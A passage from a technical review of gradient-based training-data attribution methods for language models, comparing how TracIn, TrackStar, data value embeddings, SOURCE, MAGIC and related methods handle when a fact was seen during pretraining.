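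*Data Shapley in One Training Run* warns that TracInCP results depend heavily on which checkpoints a researcher selects, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions the risk to accuracy. Different checkpoints can also highlight different content. The score picked out more mislabelled deer and frogs at the image classifier's 30th pass and more trucks at its 150th. Pruthi and colleagues think this is because the model learned the classes at different times.

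Normalization replaces the dot product with the cosine similarity, which divides out the length of both gradients. Researchers use it because a few examples with very large gradients otherwise dominate the ranking. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, uses cosine similarity so that long answers do not dominate. In the example, the two gradients always point in the same direction, so the cosine is 1 at every checkpoint and all facts score 3.00. This removes the recency bias, but it also hides any real recency effect, and the fact that the model never saw scores as high as the others.

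Real documents and questions differ in wording, so the cosine can change when the model learns the fact. If it rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the early fact would score 1.20 and the late fact 0.66. If it fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the scores would be 0.90 and 1.44. The formula doesn't determine whether the cosine rises or falls, so a tester has to measure it.

### The 2022 fact-tracing benchmark

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built what they describe as the first quantitative benchmark for fact tracing, which means finding the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. They fine-tuned the 580-million-weight model mT5-base on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts whose facts earlier researchers had labelled. They asked the model about a fact and checked whether an attribution method ranked the sentences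 stating it above the others. Scoring every sentence would have taken too much compute, so they scored only the sentences stating the fact, 100 that shared many words with the question, 100 with the same answer and 100 random ones.

The model already knew some of the facts before fine-tuning. If its loss on a question is almost zero when fine-tuning starts, the question's gradient is close to zero at every fine-tuning checkpoint, so the score is uninformative for every candidate. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation. To limit it, they reported results for questions that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards.

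The researchers compared TracIn with BM25, a search-engine formula that counts the words a sentence shares with the question, gives rare words more weight and does not use the model. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which gives each question a score of 1 if its highest-ranked true sentence comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, then averages the scores. BM25 reached 0.78. TracIn reached 0.49 with gradients from fine-tuning checkpoints and 0.62 with gradients from pretraining checkpoints.

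The pretraining checkpoints came from updates 5,100, 10,200 and 15,300 of 80,000, before fine-tuning began, so every term in that score was hypothetical. It still found the right sentences more often. This may be because gradients carry more information before the model learns a fact, as in the five-checkpoint example. It could also be because the two models differed in other ways, including the format of their training text. Akyürek and colleagues found that small changes in format affected the results.

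For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the order was reversed. TracIn scored 0.64 with fine-tuning checkpoints and 0.54 with pretraining ones. Saturation alone would predict the opposite, since the model already knew these facts when fine-tuning began. Normalization may explain part of this, because a small gradient can still point in a useful direction. Akyürek and colleagues also warn against comparing the two groups of facts directly. Facts learned in pretraining had 2.5 times as many supporting sentences as those learned in fine-tuning, presumably because a model learns frequently mentioned facts first. In a natural corpus, then, when a model learns a fact is hard to separate from how common the fact is.

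A cleaner test used 5,000 invented entities linked by random relations. Each entity had four written forms, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so that matching words would help less. The pretrained model answered none of the questions, and the fine-tuned model answered 81 percent. TracIn now reached a mean reciprocal rank of 1.00 and BM25 0.88. But because the synthetic facts removed prior knowledge, word overlap and earlier sources all at once, the improvement does not show how much of the original failure was due to saturation. All the facts also entered in one fine-tuning run, so the test could not have exposed a recency bias.

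The choice of checkpoints mattered less than normalization. Leaving out normalization cut the mean reciprocal rank by 0.33 with the pretraining checkpoints and by 0.03 with the fine-tuning checkpoints, the latter within the variation between samples of questions. The best single checkpoint did about as well as three combined.

### TrackStar and the tail-patch measure

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended fact tracing to a whole pretraining corpus. They are not the group that injected the passage about the Zorgon-Calidus government. Their method, TrackStar, computes its score from the final checkpoint. It rescales each gradient by the typical gradient sizes that the optimizer recorded, compresses it to 65,536 numbers, reduces the components that all the test questions share, and takes the cosine similarity.

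"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" tested TrackStar on a model with 8 billion parameters, using 5,415 factual prompts. In a search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.365, compared with 0.592 for BM25, a keyword-search method. A plain gradient product scored 0.064, and normalizing it raised this to 0.266. Across all 365 million passages of the training corpus, TrackStar scored 0.338 and BM25 0.687. With neither normalization nor the correction for shared components, TrackStar scored only 0.003 on this corpus, often because it retrieved long, irrelevant passages with large gradients.

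The passage that states a fact may not be the one that most changes the model's answer, so the researchers added a second measure, the tail-patch score. They took one training step on a single retrieved passage, using the finished model and its pretraining settings, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. They averaged this over the ten highest-ranked passages for each prompt. In the Wikipedia test, TrackStar's passages raised the probability by 0.90 percentage points, BM25's by 0.41 and the sentences known to state the fact by 0.52. In the full corpus, the gain was 2.11 points for TrackStar and 0.83 for BM25.

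A tail-patch step resembles an insertion at the last update, because the remaining learning rate is zero and no later update can overwrite the passage. The model trained for 187,000 updates. Its learning rate warmed up over the first 10,000 and then fell with the inverse square root of the step, ending at about 23 percent of its peak. A passage used at update 20,000 was trained at about 71 percent of the peak rate, when the model was much less developed, and 167,000 updates followed. Training covered the corpus twice, so each passage also had a second exposure. The tail-patch score measures the immediate effect of one more exposure, which can differ greatly from the effect of the original exposures.

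A good tail-patch result is weak evidence that a final-checkpoint score identifies historical influence, because both concern what one more training step would do. Agreement between them shows only that the score predicts the effect of further training well. The two need not agree, though. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues were surprised that normalization improved the tail-patch scores, since it discounts passages that have large effects on everything, and concluded that it mainly removes noise.

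*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) uses further training as the reference for gradient-based scores, which makes sense if the aim is to understand how sensitive the finished model is to its data. The paper reports that the attribution scores in one comparison shifted up or down by a constant that varied between epochs (full passes over the data). Such a shift does not change the ranking of candidates scored together, but it can distort a comparison of score sizes.

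Saturation also affects tail-patching. A step on a sentence stating the fact raised the probability by 0.32 points when the model already answered the prompt correctly, and by 1.10 points when it answered wrongly. An injected document that the model has forgotten could therefore have a higher tail-patch score than one that taught it a fact it still remembers. Using tail-patching as the ground truth for a timing test would risk reversing the order of early and late facts.

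Saturation may also affect which passages a method retrieves. TrackStar's top results contained fewer passages that stated the fact when its two entities appeared together in at least 10,000 passages. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues attribute part of this to ambiguous prompts, such as one that asks for the country of a place called "City". They suggest that the model may also have learned such common facts early, which would leave only small gradients at the end of training.

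### Checks for a timing bias

The most direct check compares how the score and the true influence, measured by twin runs, change with insertion step. A tester averages each quantity over the facts inserted at each step, then divides each series by its overall mean because the two have different units. If the series rise or fall together, the score's trend reflects the model's own behaviour. If the score rises faster than the true influence, it has a recency bias, and if it rises more slowly or falls, it favours early examples.

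In the OLMo 2 run, for example, the final effect rose by about 1.6 percent of its mean for every 1,000 updates (confidence interval roughly 1.0 to 2.4 percent). A score that rose by 10 percent per 1,000 updates on the same documents would clearly favour late examples, and one that fell by 10 percent would favour early ones. The effect would need to be measured separately for a run with a different schedule.

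Rank correlations within a single batch cannot replace this comparison. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* measures how well a method ranks the examples within each training step. Multiplying all the scores from one step by ten would not change those rankings, so a method could do very well on this measure and still greatly overrate late examples.

Another check uses placebo facts, which the tester writes from the same templates, leaves out of training and scores as if they were candidates. If these placebos score about as high as the inserted facts, the score reflects what the model could learn from the text, and a high rank for an injected document is no evidence that the document had any effect. For a stricter version, the tester scores the same document at the twin run's checkpoints, so that any difference in the score comes from the checkpoints after the insertion step.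 In the five-checkpoint example, the twin would give both facts a score of 3.00, compared with 1.20 and 2.82 in the original run. Training on a fact lowered its score, so the score can't be read as the amount the model learned from that fact.

For a checkpoint-summed score, the tester should also calculate the share that comes from checkpoints before the insertion step. In the example, that share is 83 percent for the early fact and 99 percent for the late one. If the late fact's advantage disappears when those terms are removed, they caused it. But deleting them does not correct the score, because the early fact then has four terms and the late fact only one. The sums become 0.20 and 0.02, so the bias now favours early facts.

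Saving the weights just before and just after a few insertion steps lets a tester check the gradient approximation by comparing the summed predicted contributions of all the examples in the batch with the measured change in the loss on the question. A poor match suggests that the formula does not describe the actual update, for instance because it assumes plain gradient descent and the model was trained with AdamW. If the match is good early in training and poor late, or the reverse, this error alone can produce a slope in the scores. A good match at both times shows only that the score captures the immediate effect, since the check does not cover later overwriting.

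Finally, the tester can recompute the scores with different sets of checkpoints, with and without learning-rate weights, and with and without normalization. If the order of early and late facts changes between versions, as it does in the example, the order depends on how the scores are calculated, and no single version's order is evidence of a recency effect in the model. Even if all versions agree, they may share an error, because they all omit the effect of later training on the inserted fact.

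## Using attribution methods that account for when an example was seen

To handle timing correctly, a score has to reflect how much training on an example changed the model and how much of that change later training removed. Several methods attempt this, and they differ mainly in how much compute they use and what a developer has to save during training. The method that uses the least compute adds almost nothing to the training time but ignores later overwriting. The most exact method takes several times the compute of the original run for every question.

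### Crediting each update during training

In-Run Data Shapley, the method in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a group's gain among its members by averaging what each member adds to every possible subgroup. Here the group is one training batch, and the gain is the fall in the loss on a test question during that update. If the loss changes linearly over one small update, adding up an example's shares over the run gives the TracIn formula. The score therefore includes the learning rate when the example was seen but doesn't account for later updates overwriting its effect, and it tends to be higher for early examples.

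Computing a separate gradient for every example would slow training greatly, so the researchers extract the gradient dot products from the backward pass that already computes the batch gradient. With enough GPU memory, training then runs as fast as usual. However, the tester has to choose the questions before training starts, which is easy with invented facts because the tester writes the questions too.

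On GPT-2, the estimate was generally within 10 percent of the measured change in loss at an update. A version that includes curvature reduced the error to below 4 percent, but it takes two backward passes. About 16 percent of the Pile had negative scores, and a model trained without such text learned faster and performed better. These results support using the method to filter out bad data, but they do not show whether an early document's credit matches its effect on the finished model.

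The scores also changed with the stage of training. Early in training, general text received a large share of the credit regardless of the target task, while text related to the task dominated later. Since later batches may have undone some of the early gains, the early share probably overstates how much general text contributed to the final model.

A tester can partly correct this by multiplying each credit by the fraction of an example's effect that survived in a pilot run. For the OLMo 2 documents, this would reduce a roughly fourfold gap between early and late insertions to almost nothing, in line with the measured final effects. The correction is an average, so it cannot show which early documents' effects survived better than others.

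### Data value embeddings

Wang and colleagues model the overwriting itself. In the formula for trajectory-specific influence, everything except the test question's gradient depends only on the document and the training that followed it. They compute that part once for each document and call it the data value embedding. The document's score for any new question is the dot product of this embedding and the question's gradient at the final weights, so the questions can be chosen after training.

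The calculation starts at the last update and works backwards. For a document with gradient g and learning rate η at its own update,

embedding = η (g − Mg).

The matrix M starts at zero. After each update, the algorithm takes each document in that batch, multiplies its embedding by the transpose of its gradient, and adds the result to M. M therefore summarizes all later training. For a document with gradient g, Mg is the part of the document's change that later training will remove.

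Suppose a model with one weight is trained on three documents, one per update, with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1 each time. The last document's embedding is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which makes M equal to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The middle document's embedding is 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12, and M rises to 0.4 + 0.12 × 2 = 0.64. The first document's embedding is 0.2 × (1 − 0.64) = 0.072. If the model instead has a second weight and the middle document's gradient lies entirely along it, the middle document does not affect the first document's change, and the first embedding has a length of 0.12 instead of 0.072.

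For a real model, M would have as many rows and columns as there are weights. Wang and colleagues therefore shrink the gradients with random projections, which roughly preserve dot products, and treat each layer separately. They must still save a compressed gradient for every example at the update that used it. For Pythia-410M and 1 percent of the Pile, the stored embeddings took up 171 gigabytes. Ordinary checkpoints do not contain these gradients, so a developer who did not save them would have to repeat the run.

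The backward calculation processed about 668 examples per second on one GPU, compared with 42 for LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions that has to recompute every gradient at the final weights. The same method can compute embeddings for intermediate checkpoints, so a tester can track how one document's influence changes as training continues.

Wang and colleagues checked the scores against true removal by training a small network on MNIST with plain stochastic gradient descent, then retraining it without individual images while keeping everything else the same, including the batch order. They removed images from only the last pass over the data in one version and from every pass in another. In both versions, the embeddings ranked the images much as retraining did, while influence functions correlated very weakly with the true effects. But removal from the last pass leaves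 relatively little later training, so that version provides little evidence about facts inserted early in a long run.

### Three regimes on Pythia-410M

Wang and colleagues used data value embeddings to produce the Pythia-410M curve, in which influence is very high during a brief warm-up phase, then drops and gradually rises. They averaged the scores within each training batch, using the final model's loss on held-out text from the Pile.

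Every score is divided by the learning rate of its batch, so the late rise does not show that late data had more total effect. Suppose a middle batch has an adjusted score of 1 and a learning rate at 80 percent of the peak, while a late batch has an adjusted score of 3 and a learning rate at 10 percent of the peak. The middle batch had more effect, because their actual influences are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.3. The learning rate is usually low at the end of training and in the first updates of a warm-up, so the adjustment raises the scores at both ends of the curve.

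Wang and colleagues' explanation is that gradients start large and shrink quickly, so later updates do not erase all of the earliest documents' effect. In the long middle stretch of training, gradients are fairly stable, and earlier documents lose more influence because more training follows them. Similar later documents reduce a document's influence the most, so an invented fact that appears once should keep more influence than ordinary text from the same batch, and a timing curve for ordinary text may not apply to it.

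The explanation for the warm-up phase is less certain than the one for the later decline. The formula assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, in which updates are proportional to gradients, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they use it as a stand-in for Adam. Adam divides gradients by their recent typical size, so large early gradients do not produce proportionally large updates, and the formula may exaggerate the earliest documents' influence.

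A separate experiment suggests that the early phase matters somewhat. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-410M on batches chosen so that their gradients matched those of validation text. Choosing batches this way only during the first 2,000 updates and after update 20,000 worked about as well as doing it throughout. Doing it only during the first 2,000 updates, less than 4 percent of training, gave about half of the full gain. This result does not depend on the influence formula or on dividing by the learning rate. However, it concerns the general quality of the training mixture, and the model could still forget a single fact from the same phase.

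Timing can also change which document ranks first. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for three passes over a Wikipedia dataset and used a training text about a military video game as the test example. After the second and third passes, that same text had the highest score. After the first pass, a text about war history ranked above it, because the video game text had appeared during the stretch of low influence. This would count as a failure in an injection test that requires the inserted document to rank first.

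### Following AdamW's updates

AdamW-influence, the adapted formula in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, traces the missing gradient's effect on the weights and on AdamW's running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Like the calculation for data value embeddings, it runs backwards through training, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of updates.

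The table gives further rank correlations between each formula's estimates and the effect of true removal, all for models trained with AdamW.

| Model and task | Learning rate | AdamW formula | Plain formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, digit images | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Convolutional network, digit images | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
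| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The AdamW formula was better in every setting, but it was still poor at the higher learning rates. Nearly all of its remaining error came from treating the effect of a removal as linear at each later update.

The researchers derived an estimate of this error that needs no retraining. Across individual examples, it correlated with the true error at 0.83 to 0.89, high enough to help a tester decide which facts most need a twin run.

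They also used the scores to choose training data and varied how many future updates the influence calculation covered. A short window often worked as well as covering the whole run, or better, because errors build up as the window gets longer. The best window was longer at lower learning rates.

### Movement towards the final weights

Many released models come with checkpoints but without stored gradients. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) uses such checkpoints and does not need a test question. The method scores an example by how much its update reduces the squared distance between the current weights and the final weights. If a weight is at 0 and ends training at 10, an update of 3 reduces the squared distance from 100 to 49, so the example scores 51. An update of −1 raises the squared distance to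 121, so the example scores −21.

For each example, the method computes the gradient at the last checkpoint before the model trained on it and multiplies it by the learning rate at the actual update, which accounts for the size of the step. Later overwriting affects the score only through the final weights. Suppose a fact changes the weights by d in a direction that no other text uses, and a fraction s of the change survives. The score is (2s − 1)d², which is positive only if more than half survives. With the surviving fractions from OLMo 2, an early fact would score −0.58d² and a late one 0.64d², even if both had the same final effect on the model's answer. In practice, thousands of documents change the weights in overlapping directions, so an individual fact's score is a poor measure of how well the model remembers it.

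Nishida and colleagues applied the measure to 18 versions of Pythia with 154 checkpoints each. In the 1.4-billion-weight version, which they analysed in most detail, the average score peaked around update 40,000 of 143,000 and then declined. The share of examples that moved the model away from its final weights stayed at or below about 1 percent for most of the first 70,000 updates and rose to between 8 and 10 percent near the end. Some of the late decline in the average score follows from the measure's definition, because the remaining distance to the final weights shrinks to zero.

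The kinds of text with the highest scores also changed. The researchers sorted examples into 26 subject areas and looked at the top and bottom 5 percent of scores in each stretch of training. Computing and science texts were common at the bottom in the first half, but their share at the top grew later, while books and literature became more common at the bottom. Texts that a large Pythia model predicted poorly received a larger share of the credit in the middle of training, but not at the end. These patterns were broadly the same across model sizes, starting weights and data orders, except in one run that earlier researchers had identified as an outlier.

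When Nishida and colleagues instead computed TracIn-style scores for validation text from four subject areas, the results varied by area, and the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently. The shift therefore describes progress towards one set of final weights and may not hold for the model's ability on a given task.

To check the checkpoint approximation, they repeated three stretches of the smallest model's training and saved the weights at every update. The correlation between approximate and exact scores was 0.62 for updates 1,000 to 2,000, 0.81 for updates 10,000 to 11,000 and 0.95 for updates 100,000 to 101,000. The approximation is worst early in training, when the weights change most between checkpoints. The scores also depend on the end point. Measuring distance to the weights at update 140,000 hardly changed the rankings, but much earlier end points gave very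 different rankings. Like data value embeddings, the method divides each batch's update among its examples as if the optimizer were plain stochastic gradient descent.

### Averaging over segments of training

Bae and colleagues' SOURCE method also uses saved checkpoints, and it estimates a document's influence on a particular answer. It assumes that the average gradient, curvature and learning rate stay constant within each segment of training. Along a direction with curvature h, the fraction of a document's effect that survives a later segment is exp(−h × sum of the segment's learning rates), so the estimate accounts for the learning rate remaining after the model saw the document.

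The table shows how much detail this recovers in the one-direction example with linear decay and a = 4. It compares the exact influence with what SOURCE would estimate given the exact curvature.

| Training remaining | Exact influence | SOURCE, one segment | SOURCE, three equal segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (early fact) | 0.178 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| 0.5 (middle fact) | 0.303 | 0.216 | 0.292 |
| 0.1 (late fact) | 0.098 | 0.216 | 0.149 |

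With one segment, all three facts get the same score, as they would from an influence function. Three segments put them in the right order. But every fact in the last third gets a score of 0.149, including one inserted with 2 percent of training left, whose true influence is 0.020. A tester can reduce this error by using more segments near the end, where the learning rate changes quickly relative to its size.

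Bae and colleagues typically used six checkpoints and three segments. SOURCE then takes six times as much compute as influence functions because it repeats the calculation at every checkpoint. A variant that averages the weights within each segment takes three times as much. SOURCE requires a record of only the segment in which the model trained on a document, not the exact update. The formula would therefore also score a placebo fact that the model never trained on, as long as the tester assigned it to a segment.

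To evaluate SOURCE, the researchers retrained models on many random subsets of the data. They added up the scores of the examples in each subset and compared the totals with the retrained models' results. The rank correlation between these totals and the results is a standard measure called the linear datamodeling score. SOURCE scored higher than TracIn, influence functions and other methods on almost every task, with models ranging from 560,000 to 120 million weights.

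Two of the tests concern timing. The first used models stopped after three passes over the data, well before they had converged. SOURCE did best on these models, and influence functions did worse than TracIn. The second used image models trained on one dataset and then on another, and measured how the first dataset affected the final model's predictions on the second. SOURCE again performed strongly, because it could treat the two stages separately.

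When the researchers removed only one example at a time, however, the correlation dropped sharply for all methods, including SOURCE. An injection test with one copy of each fact also requires predicting the effect of a single example. The reported successes are therefore better evidence about large groups of early or late documents than about a single document.

### Replaying the run backwards

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the averages and approximations above by differentiating through the entire training run. It gives every training example a weight of 1, where 0 would mean removing the example. It then calculates how a tiny change in each example's weight would affect the final model's loss on a question. Researchers call this derivative a metagradient.

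MAGIC starts with the gradient of the question's loss at the end of training. For each update, from the last to the first, it reloads the batch and the optimizer state and computes how each example's weight affects the loss through that update. It then converts the gradient with respect to the state after the update into the gradient with respect to the state before it. The state includes Adam's running averages, so the method doesn't need to approximate the optimizer. If the model trains on an example several times, MAGIC adds up the contributions, but a tester could keep them separate to score each exposure.

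Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory. The REPLAY algorithm keeps only a few states and recomputes the others by repeating parts of training. In practice, answering one question takes about three to five times the compute of the original run. The run must be repeatable with the same starting weights, data order and other random choices.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing random subsets of the training data and retraining. With 1 percent removed, the linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as the researchers removed more data, up to 20 percent, because the derivative is exact only for tiny changes in the weights.

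The method works only if small changes in the data weights cause small changes in the derivative. Ordinary training often violates this condition, especially at the start. Ilyas and Engstrom found they could meet it by first training for a few hundred updates and treating the result as the starting point. A tester who does this cannot score facts from those first updates, which may include the whole warm-up.

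A more serious problem in long pretraining runs is that scores can become too large for the computer to represent. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 million and 152 million weights from scratch on a mixture of web text and invented arithmetic exercises. They used MAGIC to estimate how blocks of training text affected the models' answers to a type of problem absent from training. In the smaller model's run of 30,518 updates, the gradient passing backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per update, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. As a result, 44.7 percent of the scores overflowed. Because the calculation runs backwards through training, the overflow affects the scores of the earliest text.

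In Speck and Shepard's experiment, the distance between the weights of two nearly identical runs grew quickly and then levelled off. The derivative describes only the first, tiny divergence, and extending such growth without limit would wrongly imply that removing one early document has an enormous effect.

Lee and colleagues capped the size of the backward gradient, which removed the overflow but did not make the attribution scores useful. The linear datamodeling scores were 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, and with 12 retrained models each, neither was distinguishable from chance. Changing the optimizer's settings to make training more stable stopped the model from learning the arithmetic at all.

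Short training windows worked much better. The researchers started from a saved checkpoint of the larger model, trained for 100 more updates and scored only the text in those updates. Across four windows, the typical linear datamodeling score was between 0.86 and 0.99, while a gradient product from a single checkpoint scored near zero on the same retrained models. In the smaller model, a window of 400 updates scored −0.08, but its batches were also smaller, so length may not be the only cause.

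A window that ends with the run gives the final influence of a fact inserted in the last hundred or so updates. A window around an earlier fact ends before most of the overwriting has happened, so it gives only the influence at that point. A tester would still need a surviving fraction, from a pilot run or a twin run, to estimate how much of that influence remained in the finished model.

Even an accurate window score applies only to one run. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the correlations between runs in how individual blocks ranked were only −0.01 to 0.09. Patterns for whole types of text were more consistent. For instance, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were consistently overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

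### Scoring many questions with fewer replays

A timing test may involve hundreds of invented facts, each with its own question, and MAGIC would need a separate replay for each question. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of replays by running each one on a weighted combination of questions. Because differentiation is linear, each replay gives the same weighted combination of the individual scores. The method estimates the individual scores from a limited number of these measurements, each of which also needs one extra forward pass through training.

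They developed two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE minimizes the total error in the scores, so it favours questions on which the training data had large effects. SPELL treats all questions equally and aims for a high linear datamodeling score. For a language model with 92 million weights and 500 questions, 500 separate replays scored 0.995. With 100 replays, SPELL scored 0.545 and MAGE 0.434, and with 50 replays they scored 0.393 and 0.298. The researchers attributed only a fine-tuning stage with 2,048 examples, so it is unclear whether using fewer replays would work as well for pretraining.

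A document that states an invented fact may affect mainly the question about that fact. If so, one replay on the sum of all the questions' losses gives each document a score close to its influence on its own question. But small effects on the other questions add up, and in both the OLMo 2 and GPT-2 insertion experiments, inserted text changed predictions on text the model had not read. A tester could check these scores by also replaying a few questions separately.

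### Matching the method to the run

The choice between a twin run and MAGIC depends first on how many documents need scores. For one known document, a twin run measures the actual effect with at most one more training run, while MAGIC approximates it using three to five times the original compute. MAGIC is better for finding which of millions of documents influenced one answer, because a single replay scores all of them.

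The other constraint is what the developers saved. None of these methods can recover timing from a released model without earlier checkpoints. The table lists them roughly in order of compute, except for the method in the last row, which covers only a short part of a training run.

| Method | What the run must provide | Extra compute | What the score estimates | Later overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
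| In-Run Data Shapley | Access during training, with questions chosen in advance | Almost none | Immediate effect of each exposure | Left out |
| Data value embedding | A compressed gradient for every example at its own update | Less than the original run, plus large storage | Influence of one exposure on the final model, assuming plain gradient descent | Included for every later update |
| AdamW-influence | A record of the whole training run | Grows with the number of updates | Influence of one exposure on the final model, under AdamW | Included for every later update |
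| Distance to final weights | Regular checkpoints, data order and learning rates | About one gradient per scored example | Movement towards the final weights, without any question | Only through the final weights |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, such as six | Three to six times that of influence functions | Average influence of an example from a given segment | Average for each later segment |
| MAGIC, whole run | An exactly repeatable run | Three to five training runs per question | Effect of a tiny change in each example's weight | Included, but unreliable over long runs |
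| MAGIC, short window | One checkpoint and the next 100 or so batches | Several times that of the window, per question | Influence on the model at the end of the window | Included only within the window |

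## Judging what late insertions say about facts learned early in pretraining

Many injection tests save compute by adding all their facts after pretraining or near its end. But developers often want to ask about older facts, such as Marie Curie's birthplace, which probably appears early in pretraining and many times afterwards. A late test is informative about those facts only if the model learns and stores early and late facts in much the same way and the attribution score is about equally accurate for both. Nearly all the published evidence concerns the first condition.

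### The case for late insertion

The best support comes from Chang and colleagues, who injected the same kinds of fictional passages into OLMo at three stages of pretraining. Each of the 120 passages had 15 test sentences, of which five repeat the passage, five paraphrase it, and five require the model to combine several of its statements. The model saw 40 passages once, 40 ten times word for word, and 40 ten times in different wordings, with 100 updates between exposures. Training then continued for 1,500 updates on ordinary text. This text was the same for all three checkpoints, so it cannot explain differences between the stages.

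Chang and colleagues call their measure of the immediate effect effectivity. It is the rise in the log probability of the missing phrase between the update that used the passage and the highest point in the next 50 updates:

effectivity = log probability at the peak − log probability just before the exposure.

They chose 50 updates because by then momentum has delivered almost all of a gradient's contribution. Their version of the surviving fraction, which they call retainability, compares a later point with the peak after the last exposure:

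retainability = (later log probability − log probability before the first exposure) / (log probability at the last peak − log probability before the first exposure).

If the log probability is −8 before a single exposure, −6 at the peak and −7.5 after another 1,000 updates, the effectivity is 2 and the retainability is 25 percent. Neither measure uses a twin run, so both include whatever the model learned from other text in the meantime. Taking the highest point in a noisy stretch also inflates effectivity somewhat, more so for a model whose predictions fluctuate more.

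Effectivity was higher in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, but it did not improve as pretraining progressed. Falling learning rates could have hidden an improvement, so Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the larger model with the same constant rate at every stage, the average of the three starting rates. Effectivity still did not improve. If a model gains about as much from a passage early in pretraining as late, a tester can measure the gain at any stage.

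At each stage, retainability also fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates since the peak. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although a straight line on that plot is a logarithmic decline. The slope is the share of the gain that the model loses each time the number of updates grows tenfold. At a slope of 0.25, a passage that retains 60 percent of its gain after 100 updates retains 35 percent after 1,000. The table gives the slopes for passages that the 7-billion-weight model saw ten times verbatim, tested on sentences from the passage. The shares in the second column are based on the full run of about 557,000 updates.

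| Tokens seen at restart | Share of pretraining completed | Learning rate at restart | Forgetting slope, original schedule | Forgetting slope, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 177 billion | 8% | 0.000280 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| 500 billion | 21% | 0.000237 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 trillion | 64% | 0.000101 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The late checkpoint forgot these passages more slowly on the original schedule but not at the constant learning rate, which suggests that the slower forgetting came from the lower learning rate, not from the model's maturity. A tester could then adjust the forgetting measured late in training for the higher learning rates that follow when a fact is learned early.

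Another result from Chang and colleagues supports this adjustment. They extended their fitted lines to the point where the gain would be gone. For passages repeated word for word, that point came three to four times later at the late checkpoint than at the early one, depending on the type of test sentence. The learning rate had fallen by a factor of 2.8, so the remaining learning rate would predict a delay of about that size. For paraphrased passages, the ratios ranged from 0.2 to 5 with no clear pattern.

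### What the three checkpoints leave out

The comparison covers less of pretraining than the labels "early" and "late" suggest. The early checkpoint was taken 8 percent of the way through the run, and the late one with more than a third still to go. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the very early stages, where a model may behave quite differently. To save compute, the constant-rate experiment also used a batch of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, so it changed the batch size as well as the learning rate.

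At 168 billion tokens, the 1-billion-weight model's predictions fluctuated so much that Chang and colleagues could not fit a usable forgetting slope for most types of test sentence. Its later checkpoints were stable, and so was the larger model's early checkpoint. The researchers suggest that a model may need a certain amount of training before it acquires facts steadily, and that a smaller model may need more. A test at the end of training would miss this unstable period.

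Similar immediate effects also do not imply similar final effects. Chang and colleagues followed each passage for 1,500 updates after the last exposure, about 0.3 percent of pretraining. Their fitted line for the early checkpoint reaches zero after about 100 billion tokens, or 24,000 updates, so a passage seen 8 percent of the way through training would have lost its whole effect by 12 percent. That estimate extrapolates to about 16 times the measured range, and a logarithmic decline can't continue forever because it would eventually predict a negative effect. In the OLMo 2 insertions, about a fifth of the effect of early documents remained after some 20,000 updates, though at lower learning rates and in a model that had already finished pretraining. In either case, a test of a late insertion measures the fact while much more of its effect remains than an early fact would retain by the end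 of training.

Batch size can exaggerate the difference. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch to a sixteenth while keeping each checkpoint's own learning rate, passages generally had larger immediate effects that faded sooner. For the middle checkpoint, the estimated amount of training before the effect disappeared completely fell from about 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. The drop in updates was smaller, from about 25,000 to 11,000, because each small batch contains fewer tokens. Fine-tuning tests usually use small batches, so the facts they inject are likely to have larger effects at first and fade within fewer tokens than the same facts would in a pretraining batch.

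### A model that cannot yet recall facts

A more basic objection is that a model may not yet be able to store and retrieve a fact it sees early in training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million weights from scratch on short biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the test biographies used wordings that the model had not seen for that person. The loss from guessing attributes by their overall frequencies is known, so a lower loss shows that the model has learned about individuals.

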